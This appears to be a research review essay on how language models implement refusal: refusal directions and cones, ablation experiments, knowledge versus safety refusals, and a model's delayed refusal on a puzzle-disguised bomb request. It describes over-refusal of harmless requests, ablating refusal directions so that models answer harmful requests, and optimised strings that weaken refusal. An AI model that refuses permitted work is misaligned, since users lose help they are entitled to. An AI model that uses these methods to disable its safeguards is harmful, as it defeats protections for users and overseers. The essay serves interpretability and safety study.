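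Tan also found heads that appear to oppose refusal. Copying the eight heads' outputs from a harmful instruction into a harmless one reproduced about 70 percent of the difference, although the model refused only one of three harmless instructions. When Tan also copied the outputs of five heads that attend to the previous token, the effect mostly disappeared. The opposing activity came from the harmful instruction, so benign content can't explain it.

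Later studies have found more redundancy. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) reports refusal features that stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) finds that in small Qwen models, no single direction predicts refusal as well as a classifier that uses all of the model's activity at that point. There is also some evidence of concentration. Son and colleagues scored every attention head in three fine-tuned models and found that most contribute very little to the refusal signal, though late MLPs also contribute.

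The clearest exception is *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026), which studied the connections between components, called edges, in Qwen2.5-7B. It compared runs on harmful prompts with and without the refusal direction ablated everywhere, and looked for the edges that account for the difference in the position at layer 15. A connected circuit of 699 of the 260,956 candidate edges restored 98.8 percent of that difference.

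They tested refusals with a separate set of the 3,000 highest-ranked edges.

| Condition | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Normal model | 93.8% |
| Refusal direction ablated everywhere | 6.3% |
| Only the 3,000 edges keep their normal values | 95.3% |
| Only the 3,000 edges lose their normal values | 20.3% |

This contradicts Tan less than it appears to. Tan replaced whole layers and small groups of heads, while this method ranks all the edges and keeps thousands of them. A circuit of 699 edges can also pass through many components. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu point out that their circuit restores the position after a particular intervention, and the network may not produce it from the prompt in the same way.

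The researchers compare a harmful prompt with the same prompt after ablation instead of with a harmless one. This is useful for studying whether refusal is a default because the chat format's contribution does not cancel out, so the circuit should include any constant push as well as the contribution of harm. Running the same circuit on ordinary requests could show which edges still push towards refusal and which counteract them.

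### The missing benign-removal test

No published experiment seems to have removed the benign features from an ordinary request and checked whether a safety refusal appears. Researchers have studied the removal of harm features more thoroughly. Yeo and colleagues, for instance, suppressed harm features and saw the refusal features weaken.

The nearest substitute is an experiment in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which ablated selected attention heads in a model that sometimes complied with harmful requests placed in a benign context. The model then complied less often, so the heads had been helping to prevent refusals. The experiment also ablated the heads on ordinary requests to check whether this made the model refuse everything, and the model still answered most of them.

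If these heads suppressed a default refusal, removing them should have made the model refuse ordinary requests too. It did not, which counts against the default account, but not heavily. The heads were chosen to reduce compliance with harmful requests, and different heads may suppress refusal on ordinary ones. A few remaining suppressors could also be enough to keep the model answering. Weakening the heads instead of removing them had small and inconsistent effects, so a partial intervention could easily miss a default refusal.

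The attention layers that Siu and colleagues identified would be a better place to start. On an ordinary request, researchers could remove what these layers write against the refusal direction and leave the MLPs' push in place. They would need to do this at every relevant layer at once, because later layers might otherwise compensate for the change. In the earlier example, the position would rise from 0 to 5 and the model would refuse. If the model still answered, either the constant push would be too weak to make refusal the default, or something outside this direction would be preventing refusal.

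A refusal alone would not establish the default account, though. The attention layers might write against refusal in every conversation unless they detect harm, and removing their output would also cause a refusal in that case. Researchers would still have to find out what the layers respond to, by ablating the benign features that feed into them or by giving the model neutral requests. The default account predicts that the layers would then stop writing against refusal, and that the model would refuse on safety grounds to give a soup recipe, even with the layers themselves intact.

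## Multiple refusal directions and refusal cones

Most of the experiments so far use one refusal direction, the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Researchers have also found many other directions that make a model refuse, some of them at right angles to the first. These directions could carry several kinds of warning, which would fit the added-response account, or they could be several ways of expressing one decision. Neither reading establishes whether the model refuses or complies by default.

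### Searching for refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) decided in advance what a refusal direction should do and searched for vectors that do it, instead of comparing two sets of requests. They required that adding more of the direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that ablating it make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse without changing its replies to harmless ones.

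The search begins with a random vector and improves it by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the vector by a small amount to reduce a total error:

total error = addition error + ablation error + side effects

The addition error is large if the model still answers a harmless request after the researchers add the vector. The ablation error is large if the model still refuses a harmful request after they remove it. The last term measures how much the removal changes replies to harmless requests. (In practice each term has its own weight.)

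The researchers ran this search on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Adding the resulting directions caused refusals more reliably than adding the difference of means, and ablating them did less unrelated damage. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the drop in accuracy was about 40 percent smaller on average than when ablating the difference of means.

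The search can only find directions that keep its error terms low. The researchers took their target refusals and answers from the model's replies when they added or ablated the difference of means, so they were looking for new ways to produce the same effect. The term for side effects matters more to the default account because, like Arditi and colleagues' check on harmless requests, it rules out any direction along which benign features suppress refusal. Here, though, the exclusion is part of the definition of a refusal direction.

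### From one direction to a cone

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions in which every vector has the two properties. A refusal cone contains all vectors of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

The basis vectors b have length one. They are also at right angles to each other, which stops the search from returning the same direction several times. The weights λ are never negative, because subtracting a basis vector would push the model towards answering, and at least one weight is positive. A two-dimensional cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular basis vectors. A three-dimensional cone is shaped like the corner of a room, with the basis vectors running along the three edges that meet there.

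At each step, the search draws random vectors from the cone, computes the same errors for them and for the basis vectors, and adjusts the basis. The researchers tested each finished cone with 256 random vectors and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model. Five is an approximate count, because more of the sampled vectors had little effect as the researchers added dimensions. This happened sooner in small models than in large ones. In Gemma 2 2B, results worsened considerably beyond four dimensions.

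A cone can exist even if the later layers respond to only one direction. Call that direction e, and let n be a perpendicular direction that the later layers ignore. Then the two vectors

b₁ = (e + n) / √2 and b₂ = (e − n) / √2

are at right angles, yet both contain the same amount of e. Adding either of them, or any mixture with non-negative weights, pushes the model along e, and it refuses. The same trick works in five dimensions, where each basis vector needs a cosine of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, with e. The basis vectors would then be the weakest members of the cone, which fits Wollschläger and colleagues' observation that they tend to fail first.

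The ablation results are harder to explain this way. If a harmful request is active along e but not along n, ablating b₁ removes only half of the request's activity along e, or a fifth in the five-dimensional case, so the model might well still refuse. The ablation results are therefore better evidence than the addition results that a cone reflects something more complicated than a single effective direction.

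Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of the point about addition. For small interventions, adding a vector v at strength α changes the model's output by roughly αJv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the output is to each number in the residual stream. If a vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then adding v + n has the same effect as adding v, and we can't determine which of them the network uses by measuring only the output.

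Their experiments are less convincing than the proof, and they cover five traits, such as formality and politeness, but not refusal. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector barely changed the replies, but the random vector had a length of one and may have been small compared with the steering vector. In another test, two steering vectors for sentiment pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) and led to similar replies. The replies would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

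Cones can also represent concepts other than refusal. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) uses the same construction for directions that represent whether a statement is true.

### Do the directions act independently?

If two directions u and v are perpendicular, removing v from the residual stream does not change the stream's projection onto u at that layer. But the next layer takes the whole stream as input and processes it non-linearly, so its output along u can depend on the input along v. Ablating v can therefore change the stream's projection onto u one layer later.

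To see whether this happens, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means. They ran 128 harmful instructions through the model and measured how strongly each direction appeared at the last token in every layer. Ablating either direction weakened the other in the later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if, at every layer examined,

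cos(x, u) = cos(x with v ablated, u)

and the same holds with u and v exchanged. In other words, ablating one direction leaves the other as strongly expressed as before, including any indirect effects through earlier layers. The researchers added a penalty for breaking this rule and repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be independent of the difference of means and of all the directions already found.

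Several directions passed, and ablating any one of them reduced refusals more than ablating a random vector did, though the effect shrank with each new direction. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together reduced refusals further, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference-of-means direction. Ablating several difference-of-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar further reduction. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that multiple independent mechanisms drive refusal.

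Meeting the criterion is not enough to establish that conclusion. A single decision to refuse could produce activity along two directions, and they would still meet the criterion because ablating either would leave the other unchanged. A single decision would also explain the combined effect of ablating several directions, if the later layers add up what they receive from each. To determine how many separate decisions there are, researchers would have to find out what activates each direction.

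Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether text can influence the first of their independent directions. An automated search found strings that made the direction much weaker when they appeared after a harmful instruction. So the direction is not dormant, and text can affect it without an intervention on the network. But because the search optimised the strings for this purpose, the result doesn't show what the direction responds to in ordinary requests.

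### Different refusals, similar effects

A more direct approach is to compute a direction for each kind of refusal and compare the directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* did this for 11 categories in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories include safety topics, such as hate speech and help with crimes, as well as incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories grouped together.

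Steering along any of the directions nevertheless produced similar refusal rates. The test set contained 100 requests that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. Without steering, Gemma handled half of each group correctly. With steering, it refused 92 to 100 percent of the first group and 93 to 100 percent of the second, depending on the direction.

The model was refusing nearly everything, so any difference would be hard to detect from these rates. One exception was the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen, which left both rates close to the original 50 percent. The similarity between directions may therefore depend partly on how strongly the researchers steered the model.

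The way the model refused did vary with the direction. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human. The direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced moral judgments or warnings about harm.

The ablation results were different. In Gemma, ablating any single category's direction stopped at most 14.1 percent of refusals in a pool of requests from all 11 categories, while ablating a direction computed from a mixture of the categories stopped 81.1 percent. The contrast was smaller in Qwen, where ablating one of the single-category directions stopped 73.5 percent of refusals and ablating the mixture direction stopped 87.1 percent.

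In a simple model that would explain both results in Gemma, each direction is the sum of a part common to all categories and a part specific to its own. All these parts have equal length and are at right angles to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, in the middle of the observed range. Adding any direction adds the common part, so Gemma refuses. But ablating one direction removes only half of the residual stream's activity along the common part. The specific parts largely average out across all 11 directions, so ablating the average removes 11/12 of that activity.

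The sparse autoencoders in the same study suggest a similar structure, with a core of refusal features that many categories share and a long tail of features for particular topics and styles. The researchers took all these measurements at the token just before the reply, where separate triggers may already have fed into a common response. They acknowledge that measuring at earlier positions could help separate features driven by the request from those that shape the reply. The study is therefore good evidence for a shared output stage, but it provides little evidence about how many triggers feed into it.

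### How much the wording reveals

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found separate directions for two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. One distinguishes harmful requests from neutral questions, and the other distinguishes questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says, from the same neutral questions. The cosine between the two directions is 0.252. The ordinary refusal direction has a cosine of 0.68 with the first and 0.24 with the second, so it seems to combine components for different kinds of refusal, with a larger share for harm.

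The researchers then ablated the 250 sparse-autoencoder features that went most closely with each kind.

| Features ablated | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused | Neutral questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Harmful content | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| Questions about the model | 95% | 35% | 0% |

Each ablation mainly affected its own kind of refusal. Refusals about the system prompt fell from 100 to 35 percent, but according to a second model that judged the replies, most of the lost refusals became polite evasions, and the tested model rarely disclosed anything.

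Khindkar and Povarova also added the harmful-content direction while the model answered questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80 percent of the time, so the direction had little effect on the decision. But it did change the wording. Words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random vectors of the same size had no such effect. In a separate test, they set the 250 harmful-content features to the level those features usually have on harmful requests. The model then refused 8 of 50 neutral questions, and in one refusal it described learning Spanish as potentially dangerous.

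If a direction can change the wording of a refusal without changing the decision to refuse, a refusal that mentions harm need not have been caused by harm. The wording of refusals in any benign-removal test therefore may not show whether the experiment has uncovered a default for safety or for missing knowledge.

The researchers used only 10 prompts per category to find the directions and 10 to 20 for most of the tests. They argue that the model has two separate refusal circuits, rather than two detectors that feed one shared refusal stage, because the two sets of features matter at different depths. But at layer 31, the deepest of the three layers they tested, ablating the harmful-content features also weakened refusals of questions about the model, as we would expect if the two shared a late stage.

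There is also evidence of sharing among different kinds of harm. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, identified the fifth of MLP output channels most relevant to refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, separately for crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content. They compared each pair of categories by

overlap = channels in both sets / channels in either set

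The average overlap was 0.571, ranging from 0.540 to 0.609. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.11. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.571 share about 73 percent of their channels.

Kasliwal and colleagues take this as a sign of one shared network for refusal instead of five separate ones. But they found the channels by appending either the opening of a refusal or the opening of a helpful reply to the same harmful request. This keeps the harm constant and varies the wording of the reply, so it is likely to pick out channels that handle refusal phrases. The model also refused only 4 to 12 percent of the health, legal and sexual requests on its own, so the channels for those categories are less likely to reflect how it detects harm.

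Mistaken refusals look less uniform. In the same Llama model, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* found almost the same direction for harmful requests whatever the task, but the direction for harmless requests that the model wrongly refused, such as translating an alarming sentence, varied with the task. At layer 17, the average direction for these mistakes had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests. Either several triggers cause the mistakes, or the task changes how the model represents a single trigger.

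### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Refusal triggers should be easier to detect before the point where whether the model refuses is determined. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the chat template's closing markers. The paper focuses mainly on the model's errors, where it refuses harmless requests or complies with harmful ones.

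At the end of the instruction, the model's representations of requests tended to cluster by harmfulness, even when the model had answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the template, they clustered by whether the model refused. The model thus seems to represent harm at the end of the instruction and refusal a few tokens later.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, they measured a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so the researchers could not distinguish them by refusal rates. They therefore asked the model whether an instruction could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed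 the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it.

The first half of this result is strong because the harmfulness direction pushed the model towards an affirmative word, whereas a push towards refusal phrases would have done the opposite. The second half is harder to interpret because "No" is itself a word of refusal, so the refusal direction may have promoted it regardless of how the model judged the cake. The same direction also changed the answer about making a bomb from "Certainly" to "No". *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting words that mean refusal.

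Other models show a similar separation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The angle depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, *HARC* (2026) finds the directions diverge most in the late layers.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies more across risk categories than the refusal direction does. This finding and the groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that many triggers lead to largely the same response.

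That arrangement suits the added-response account, but the harm signal can't easily explain why a model refuses a harmless request that it represents as harmless. The benign features may have been too weak to suppress a default refusal, or something other than recognised harm may have triggered the refusal, such as a phrase that training had linked to refusals. Researchers could test the default explanation by strengthening the benign features on these requests and checking whether the model answers while its harm signal stays the same. Even if it did, the refusal might not be a default, because benign features could also cancel a refusal that a phrase had triggered.

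### Why a cone has no baseline

A refusal cone describes which changes cause a model to refuse, but it doesn't identify the model's baseline. A vector that adds enough to an ordinary request's score makes the model refuse whatever the baseline is, whether such vectors span one dimension or five.

Finding that each direction has its own trigger would not settle whether refusal is a suppressed default or a response to harm. Separate directions for weapons and fraud would show that harm can add to refusal, as the added-response account says, but the chat format might already be enough to cause refusal without them. If the directions instead express a single decision, either the chat format or the harm could trigger it.

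A better test would reverse the roles of harmful and harmless requests in Wollschläger and colleagues' search. Researchers could look for directions whose ablation makes the model refuse ordinary requests on safety grounds without changing its refusals of harmful ones. The default account predicts that such directions exist, because benign features would suppress refusal through them. On the added-response account, ablation should not make the model refuse a request for a soup recipe, because nothing in the remaining activity would produce a refusal.

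Gradient descent often finds strange ways to produce a target reply, so this search would need a control, such as a second search with an arbitrary target like answering every request with a poem. If ablating a single direction can also produce poems, finding one that produces refusals would be weak evidence that refusal is a suppressed default. A failed search would be only modest evidence against the default account, since many directions might suppress refusal together.

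As a second test, researchers could measure where neutral requests lie on each representationally independent direction, since the usual refusal direction alone might miss a default that the model represents elsewhere. If neutral requests lay near ordinary requests on all of these directions, there would be few other places where a default push toward refusal could be represented. If they lay near harmful requests on one direction, and ablating it made the model answer neutral requests it had refused, the chat format would be the most likely source of those refusals.

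## Whether knowledge refusals and safety refusals share a mechanism

The best evidence that a model declines by default comes from knowledge refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that model, the chat format activates "can't answer" features unless the question is about a familiar subject. Safety refusals would have the same default if they shared the whole mechanism, starting with the chat format. If the two kinds of refusal share only the last steps, the finding about knowledge refusals is weak evidence about safety refusals.

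Son and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of knowledge refusals and safety refusals. Their results make it likely that models express both through much the same final stage, but do not show whether both have the same cause.

### Sets of four matched prompts

Each set contains a prompt for a knowledge refusal, a prompt for a safety refusal and, for each, a control prompt that the model should answer. In an example from the instructions for writing the controls, all four prompts ask how to find a phone number.

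| Prompt | Whose phone number | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusal | Zane Carter, a character in the novel *The Lost City* | Declines because he is fictional |
| Knowledge control | The Library of Congress | Answers |
| Safety refusal | Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's apartment building | Declines because the number is private |
| Safety control | The building's management office | Answers |

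Language models wrote and screened the sets, which cover 20 topics, and people checked a sample of 75. The researchers tested 269 sets on six models and kept the 213 for which every model refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each that the researchers fine-tuned further on both kinds of refusal.

This filter makes the comparison cleaner, but it also removes questions that some models decline and others answer wrongly. Those questions are the most useful for studying a default because they could show which models answer unless something triggers a refusal. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B behaves this way.

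### How much the two kinds overlap

At each layer, Son and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and computed two average shifts:

knowledge shift = mean of (knowledge refusal − its control)

safety shift = mean of (safety refusal − its control)

The cosine between the two shifts peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. The peak came between a quarter and halfway through the network, and the cosine remained high in later layers. Two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, had similar peaks of 0.78 and 0.72.

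The researchers also scaled each shift to length one and split it into a part along the direction midway between the two shifts and a remainder perpendicular to it. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. These figures add nothing to the cosine c, because they follow from it:

common part = √((1 + c) / 2)

remainder = √((1 − c) / 2)

Even two perpendicular shifts would have a common part of 0.71, so the cosine is a better guide to the overlap.

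Shared wording could produce some of this overlap. Son and colleagues argue against this by showing that the two refused prompts have less similar activations than the two controls, which also share a template. But this compares whole activations, and the shifts from control to refused prompt could still resemble each other for reasons unrelated to refusal. In the phone-number example, both refused prompts name an individual and both controls name an institution. The instructions for creating both kinds of control favoured public institutions, so part of the common direction may represent the difference between institutions and individuals. The model presumably doesn't know Sarah Johnson's number either, so that prompt could activate features for being unable to answer as well as features for privacy.

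A separate group of 125 sets, based on XSTest, gave a cosine of 0.76 in Qwen3.5 9B, so the result doesn't depend on one collection of prompts. Other studies found much less overlap. *Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan) reports an average cosine of 0.049 across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reports 0.19 in Qwen3-4B, using the layers where steering had the largest effect.

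Itai and colleagues also matched each refused prompt with an answered one, but their knowledge prompts were factual questions and their safety prompts were instructions. Son and colleagues additionally matched the knowledge prompts to the safety prompts in topic and wording. This may have removed irrelevant differences that hide a shared refusal signal, or added irrelevant similarities that look like one.

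In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) compared the safety refusal direction in 11 models with a direction that separates possible from impossible maths and coding problems. The cosine similarity averaged 0.24 and reached 0.78 in one case, but most of it came from irrelevant variation that answerable prompts also show, such as differences in topic and format. Removing this variation reduced the average to below 0.1.

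Their direction represents whether a problem has an answer, which is different from declining to answer. The models often answered the impossible problems anyway. One gave 0 for cot(−540°), which is undefined. A model that declines whenever it has no known answer should have declined here, but the problem's familiar form might have suppressed the refusal, as Karpathy's name did in Claude.

### Why the overlap looks uneven

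Son and colleagues next trained a simple classifier on one kind of refusal to separate refused prompts from controls, then tested it on the other. The table shows the range of accuracies across the six models; guessing would score 0.5.

| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on the same kind | Accuracy on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals | 0.82–0.86 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Knowledge refusals | 0.95–0.96 | 0.58–0.63 |

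A classifier trained on safety refusals was about as accurate on knowledge refusals as on safety refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals did little better than chance on safety refusals. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals depend more on the shared component, and that knowledge refusals depend more on a later assessment of whether the question is answerable.

Another explanation also fits the accuracies. Suppose both kinds of refusal add 1 to a prompt's score, and an unfamiliar target adds another 3. Knowledge refusals then score 4 and their controls 0, so a classifier trained on them puts its cutoff at 2. Safety refusals score only 1 because they contain nothing unfamiliar, so this classifier labels them all as answered and gets half of the safety prompts right, the same as guessing. A classifier trained on safety prompts can use only the refusal signal, so it puts its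 cutoff at 0.5 and gets every knowledge prompt right.

In this example, both kinds of refusal depend equally on the shared component, yet the accuracies are as uneven as the real ones. The simplest explanation of the result is that knowledge refusals contain an additional, easily detected signal. The features for unfamiliar names in Claude and Gemma 2 are obvious candidates.

### Refusing first and specifying the reason later

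Son and colleagues call their account "commit-then-specify". The model first commits to refusing through the shared component, and features in the last layers then specify whether the reason is missing knowledge or a rule.

As evidence for the late step, they isolated the part of the final layer's knowledge shift that safety refusals do not share, then measured how far the knowledge and safety shifts pointed in that direction at every layer. Both values stayed near zero through most of the network and separated sharply in the last layers.

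The researchers also calculated which words each direction makes more likely. In the fine-tuned Llama, the common direction makes "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. Along the difference between the two shifts, words such as "presently" become more likely toward the knowledge side, and words such as "illegal" and "privacy" become more likely toward the safety side.

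This is good evidence that the wording diverges late, but the reasons for refusing probably diverge much earlier. To refuse because a number is private, a model must first represent in an earlier layer that the number is private. In Claude, features for particular dangers activate the harmful-request features before any refusal begins. The uneven classifier results also appear from the early layers onwards, so the two kinds of refusal already differ in those layers.

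A direction from the final layer may miss earlier signals that lie along other directions. Son and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the measurement with directions from other layers, and the separation still came late. But vectors in the residual stream generally grow longer with depth, and the measurement doesn't correct for this, so some of the late separation may be an earlier difference that has grown.

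In the steering experiments, adding either shift to the activations on control prompts made the three fine-tuned models refuse both kinds of controls more often, with the strongest effect in Llama and the weakest in Gemma. In an illustrative pair of prompts, adding only the knowledge-specific part made the refusal mention uncertainty, while adding the safety-specific part made it mention safety.

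So adding either direction can make a model refuse, as expected if the two kinds of refusal share a final stage. But these experiments only added directions on prompts the model would otherwise have answered, so they can't show what causes a refusal that happens without intervention.

### One output with two controls

Two controls that work in opposite ways can produce the same output. On many heavy lorries, the foot brake and the spring-operated parking brake push the same rod. The parking brake is on by default and the foot brake is off, but the rod's movement looks the same in both cases.

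Refusal could work like this too. Suppose a model has a knowledge branch and a safety branch. The knowledge branch starts at +2, and a known answer subtracts 5. The safety branch starts at −3, and harm adds 5. Each branch writes its value to a common refusal direction only if that value is above zero.

| Prompt | Knowledge branch | Safety branch | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusal | +2 | −3 | 2 |
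| Knowledge control | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Safety refusal | −3 | +2 | 2 |
| Safety control | −3 | −3 | 0 |

In this model, both shifts equal 2 along the same direction, so their cosine is 1 and Son and colleagues' method would find a perfect overlap. Yet the knowledge refusal is a default that known answers suppress, while the safety refusal is a response to harm. The method subtracts answered prompts from refused ones, so it can't recover the starting value of either branch. The refusal direction can't be used to find a baseline for the same reason.

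Removing a direction tests whether both kinds of refusal need it. When Aaliyan ablated the safety direction in Llama 3.1 8B, safety refusals fell from 98 to 16 percent, while knowledge refusals went from 82 to 88 percent, a change small enough to be chance. This suggests the two kinds can differ even in their output. But ablating the knowledge direction had only a weak effect, so the model may represent knowledge refusals in a way that a single direction doesn't capture.

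*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a similar result for requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of these after the researchers ablated the safety direction. However, the paper's description of a collapse in safety refusals is hard to reconcile with its finding that ablating the core safety direction stopped only 2 to 14 percent of refusals when all 11 categories were pooled.

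Itai and colleagues found more crossover between the two kinds of refusal. When they asked Qwen3-4B who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in a real film, its answer was uncertain. After they subtracted the safety direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist. A small overlap between the safety and knowledge directions might be enough to cause this. The two directions have a cosine of 0.19, so subtracting 16 units along the safety direction, as they did, also moves the activations about 3 units along the knowledge direction. Interventions much smaller than 16 units had noticeable effects in their experiments, so the crossover doesn't require a common cause.

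### What training on one kind does to the other

If one baseline controls both kinds of refusal, training that raises or lowers it should move both in the same direction. Son and colleagues' fine-tuning results allow a rough check. They trained each model on knowledge refusals, on safety refusals, or on both in either order. Each cell of the table gives the share of prompts the model refused, first for factual questions from Natural Questions and then for harmless but alarming prompts from XSTest.

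| Further training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% / 26% | 35% / 35% | 40% / 83% |
| Safety only | 58% / 12% | 55% / 20% | 53% / 80% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 41% / 15% | 54% / 18% | 59% / 32% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 82% / 75% | 74% / 66% | 75% / 84% |

The order of training made a large difference. Models that had safety training first and knowledge training second refused most of the factual questions and most of the harmless prompts. Son and colleagues suggest that the safety training had already made the models less willing to respond in general. Another possibility is that the knowledge training undid part of the safety training, which also teaches models to answer harmless prompts that look dangerous. Knowledge training alone raised the refusal rate on the harmless prompts to 60 percent in Llama and 55 percent in Qwen, but lowered it to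 69 percent in Gemma.

We would expect that spillover in Llama and Qwen if knowledge refusals and safety refusals shared a baseline. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, also found that steering Llama 3 8B towards truthful answers made it answer harmful requests more often.

The effects of safety training alone are harder to explain with a single baseline. After it, all three models refused more factual questions and fewer harmless prompts, though refusals of harmless prompts fell only slightly in Gemma and by about half in Llama. A change in one shared baseline can't produce both effects on its own, but the training could have both raised the baseline and improved detection of harmless content. Llama and Gemma also answered fewer factual questions correctly afterwards, so they may have refused more of them partly because they could answer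 fewer.

The order of training barely changed the overlap between the two kinds of refusal. For Llama, the classifier accuracies across kinds were 0.85 and 0.63 when safety came last, and 0.85 and 0.61 when knowledge came last. But the model refused 15 percent of the harmless prompts in one case and 75 percent in the other, so the overlap is a poor guide to the default.

Intervening on both circuits within one model would be more informative. Researchers could ablate Claude's can't-answer features while it processes the request for a bleach and ammonia advertisement. If Claude then wrote the advertisement, harmful requests might trigger refusal partly by releasing the same default that makes Claude decline when it lacks knowledge. If it still refused on safety grounds, safety refusals would have a separate source, and researchers would need to test whether that source is also active by default.

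### One phenomenon or two

Researchers disagree about whether to treat refusal as a single phenomenon. Itai and colleagues use a broad definition that includes any "refusal to answer a query", whether the query is ambiguous, unanswerable or harmful. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline when the documents they receive are unreliable, separates such refusals from those that follow a safety policy and from those caused by gaps in the model's own knowledge. The broad definition is useful for predicting the effect of adding a refusal direction, because directions derived from either knowledge or safety refusals produce both kinds. When asking whether refusal is a suppressed default, it is safer to treat the two kinds as separate phenomena until an experiment traces both to the same source.

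## Requests answered at first and refused later

When asked plainly about making a bomb, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses from the first word of its reply. Lindsey and colleagues also tried a version that hides the dangerous word in a small puzzle. The model solved the puzzle, wrote the word out and began to answer, but refused at the start of the next sentence.

On the added-response account, the model answered because it had not yet detected the harm, and refused once it had. On the default account, the puzzle may have looked harmless and so suppressed a refusal that would otherwise have come immediately. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know what changed inside the network between the first sentence and the second.

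### How the model misses the request

The attribution graph for the puzzle's solution shows several operations running in parallel, each using one part of the puzzle to make one part of the answer more likely. Together they produce the right word, but the network never combines them into a representation of the thing the word names. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does not represent what it is going to write until it has written it. Consistent with this, it has about a 10 percent chance of getting the end of the word wrong.

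Once the word is part of the reply, the model can read it like any other word, but it still doesn't refuse. The researchers looked for features on that word related to harmful requests or refusals and found two plausible ones, active at only about 30 and 10 percent of their maximum on the plain question. The next few words of the reply come mainly from copying and grammar, and their graphs contain no strong path towards a refusal.

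The researchers hypothesize that the network has represented both the weapon and the user's wish for instructions, but has not combined them. Combining them would require attention, because they are at different token positions. The model then restates the request at the beginning of its answer, which puts them next to each other. Features for making the weapon now reach roughly 80 percent of the activity they show when the question is asked plainly, and they activate the harmful-request features.

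To test this, Lindsey and colleagues activated one of the features for making the weapon at an earlier word, the one that solves the puzzle. The harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse immediately. When they activated features that respond to the weapon's name in more general contexts, the probability of a refusal was at most 6 percent at every strength they tried.

The most useful part of this experiment is the contrast between the specific and general features. The researchers set the specific feature to ten times the activity it reaches later in the reply, so the refusal might have been a side effect of a very strong intervention. That is less likely because the general features failed to cause a refusal. Their failure also suggests that the topic of a request is not enough to trigger a refusal, which makes sense for a model that has to answer questions about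 the history of weapons. But the researchers tested only one prompt, and they report that the intervention can cause a refusal, not how often it does.

### Refusing or finishing the sentence

The model rarely refuses as soon as it recognises the request. Just after it restates the request, the probability that it says "I" and goes on to refuse is only about 5 percent. One word into the instructions, about 30 percent of its possible continuations still avoid giving details. The researchers checked by hand each plausible alternative after the next word and found that, by then, the model would very probably finish the sentence or clause.

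When the model is asked the plain question, similar activity in the features for making the weapon leads it to refuse from the first word. In the middle of a sentence, that activity mostly does not lead to a refusal, so recognising the harm is not enough to make the model refuse at that point. The tendency to refuse competes with the tendency to finish what the model has begun to write, and the two can be close in strength. When the researchers changed a single word of the puzzle, the model refused with high probability straight after restating the request.

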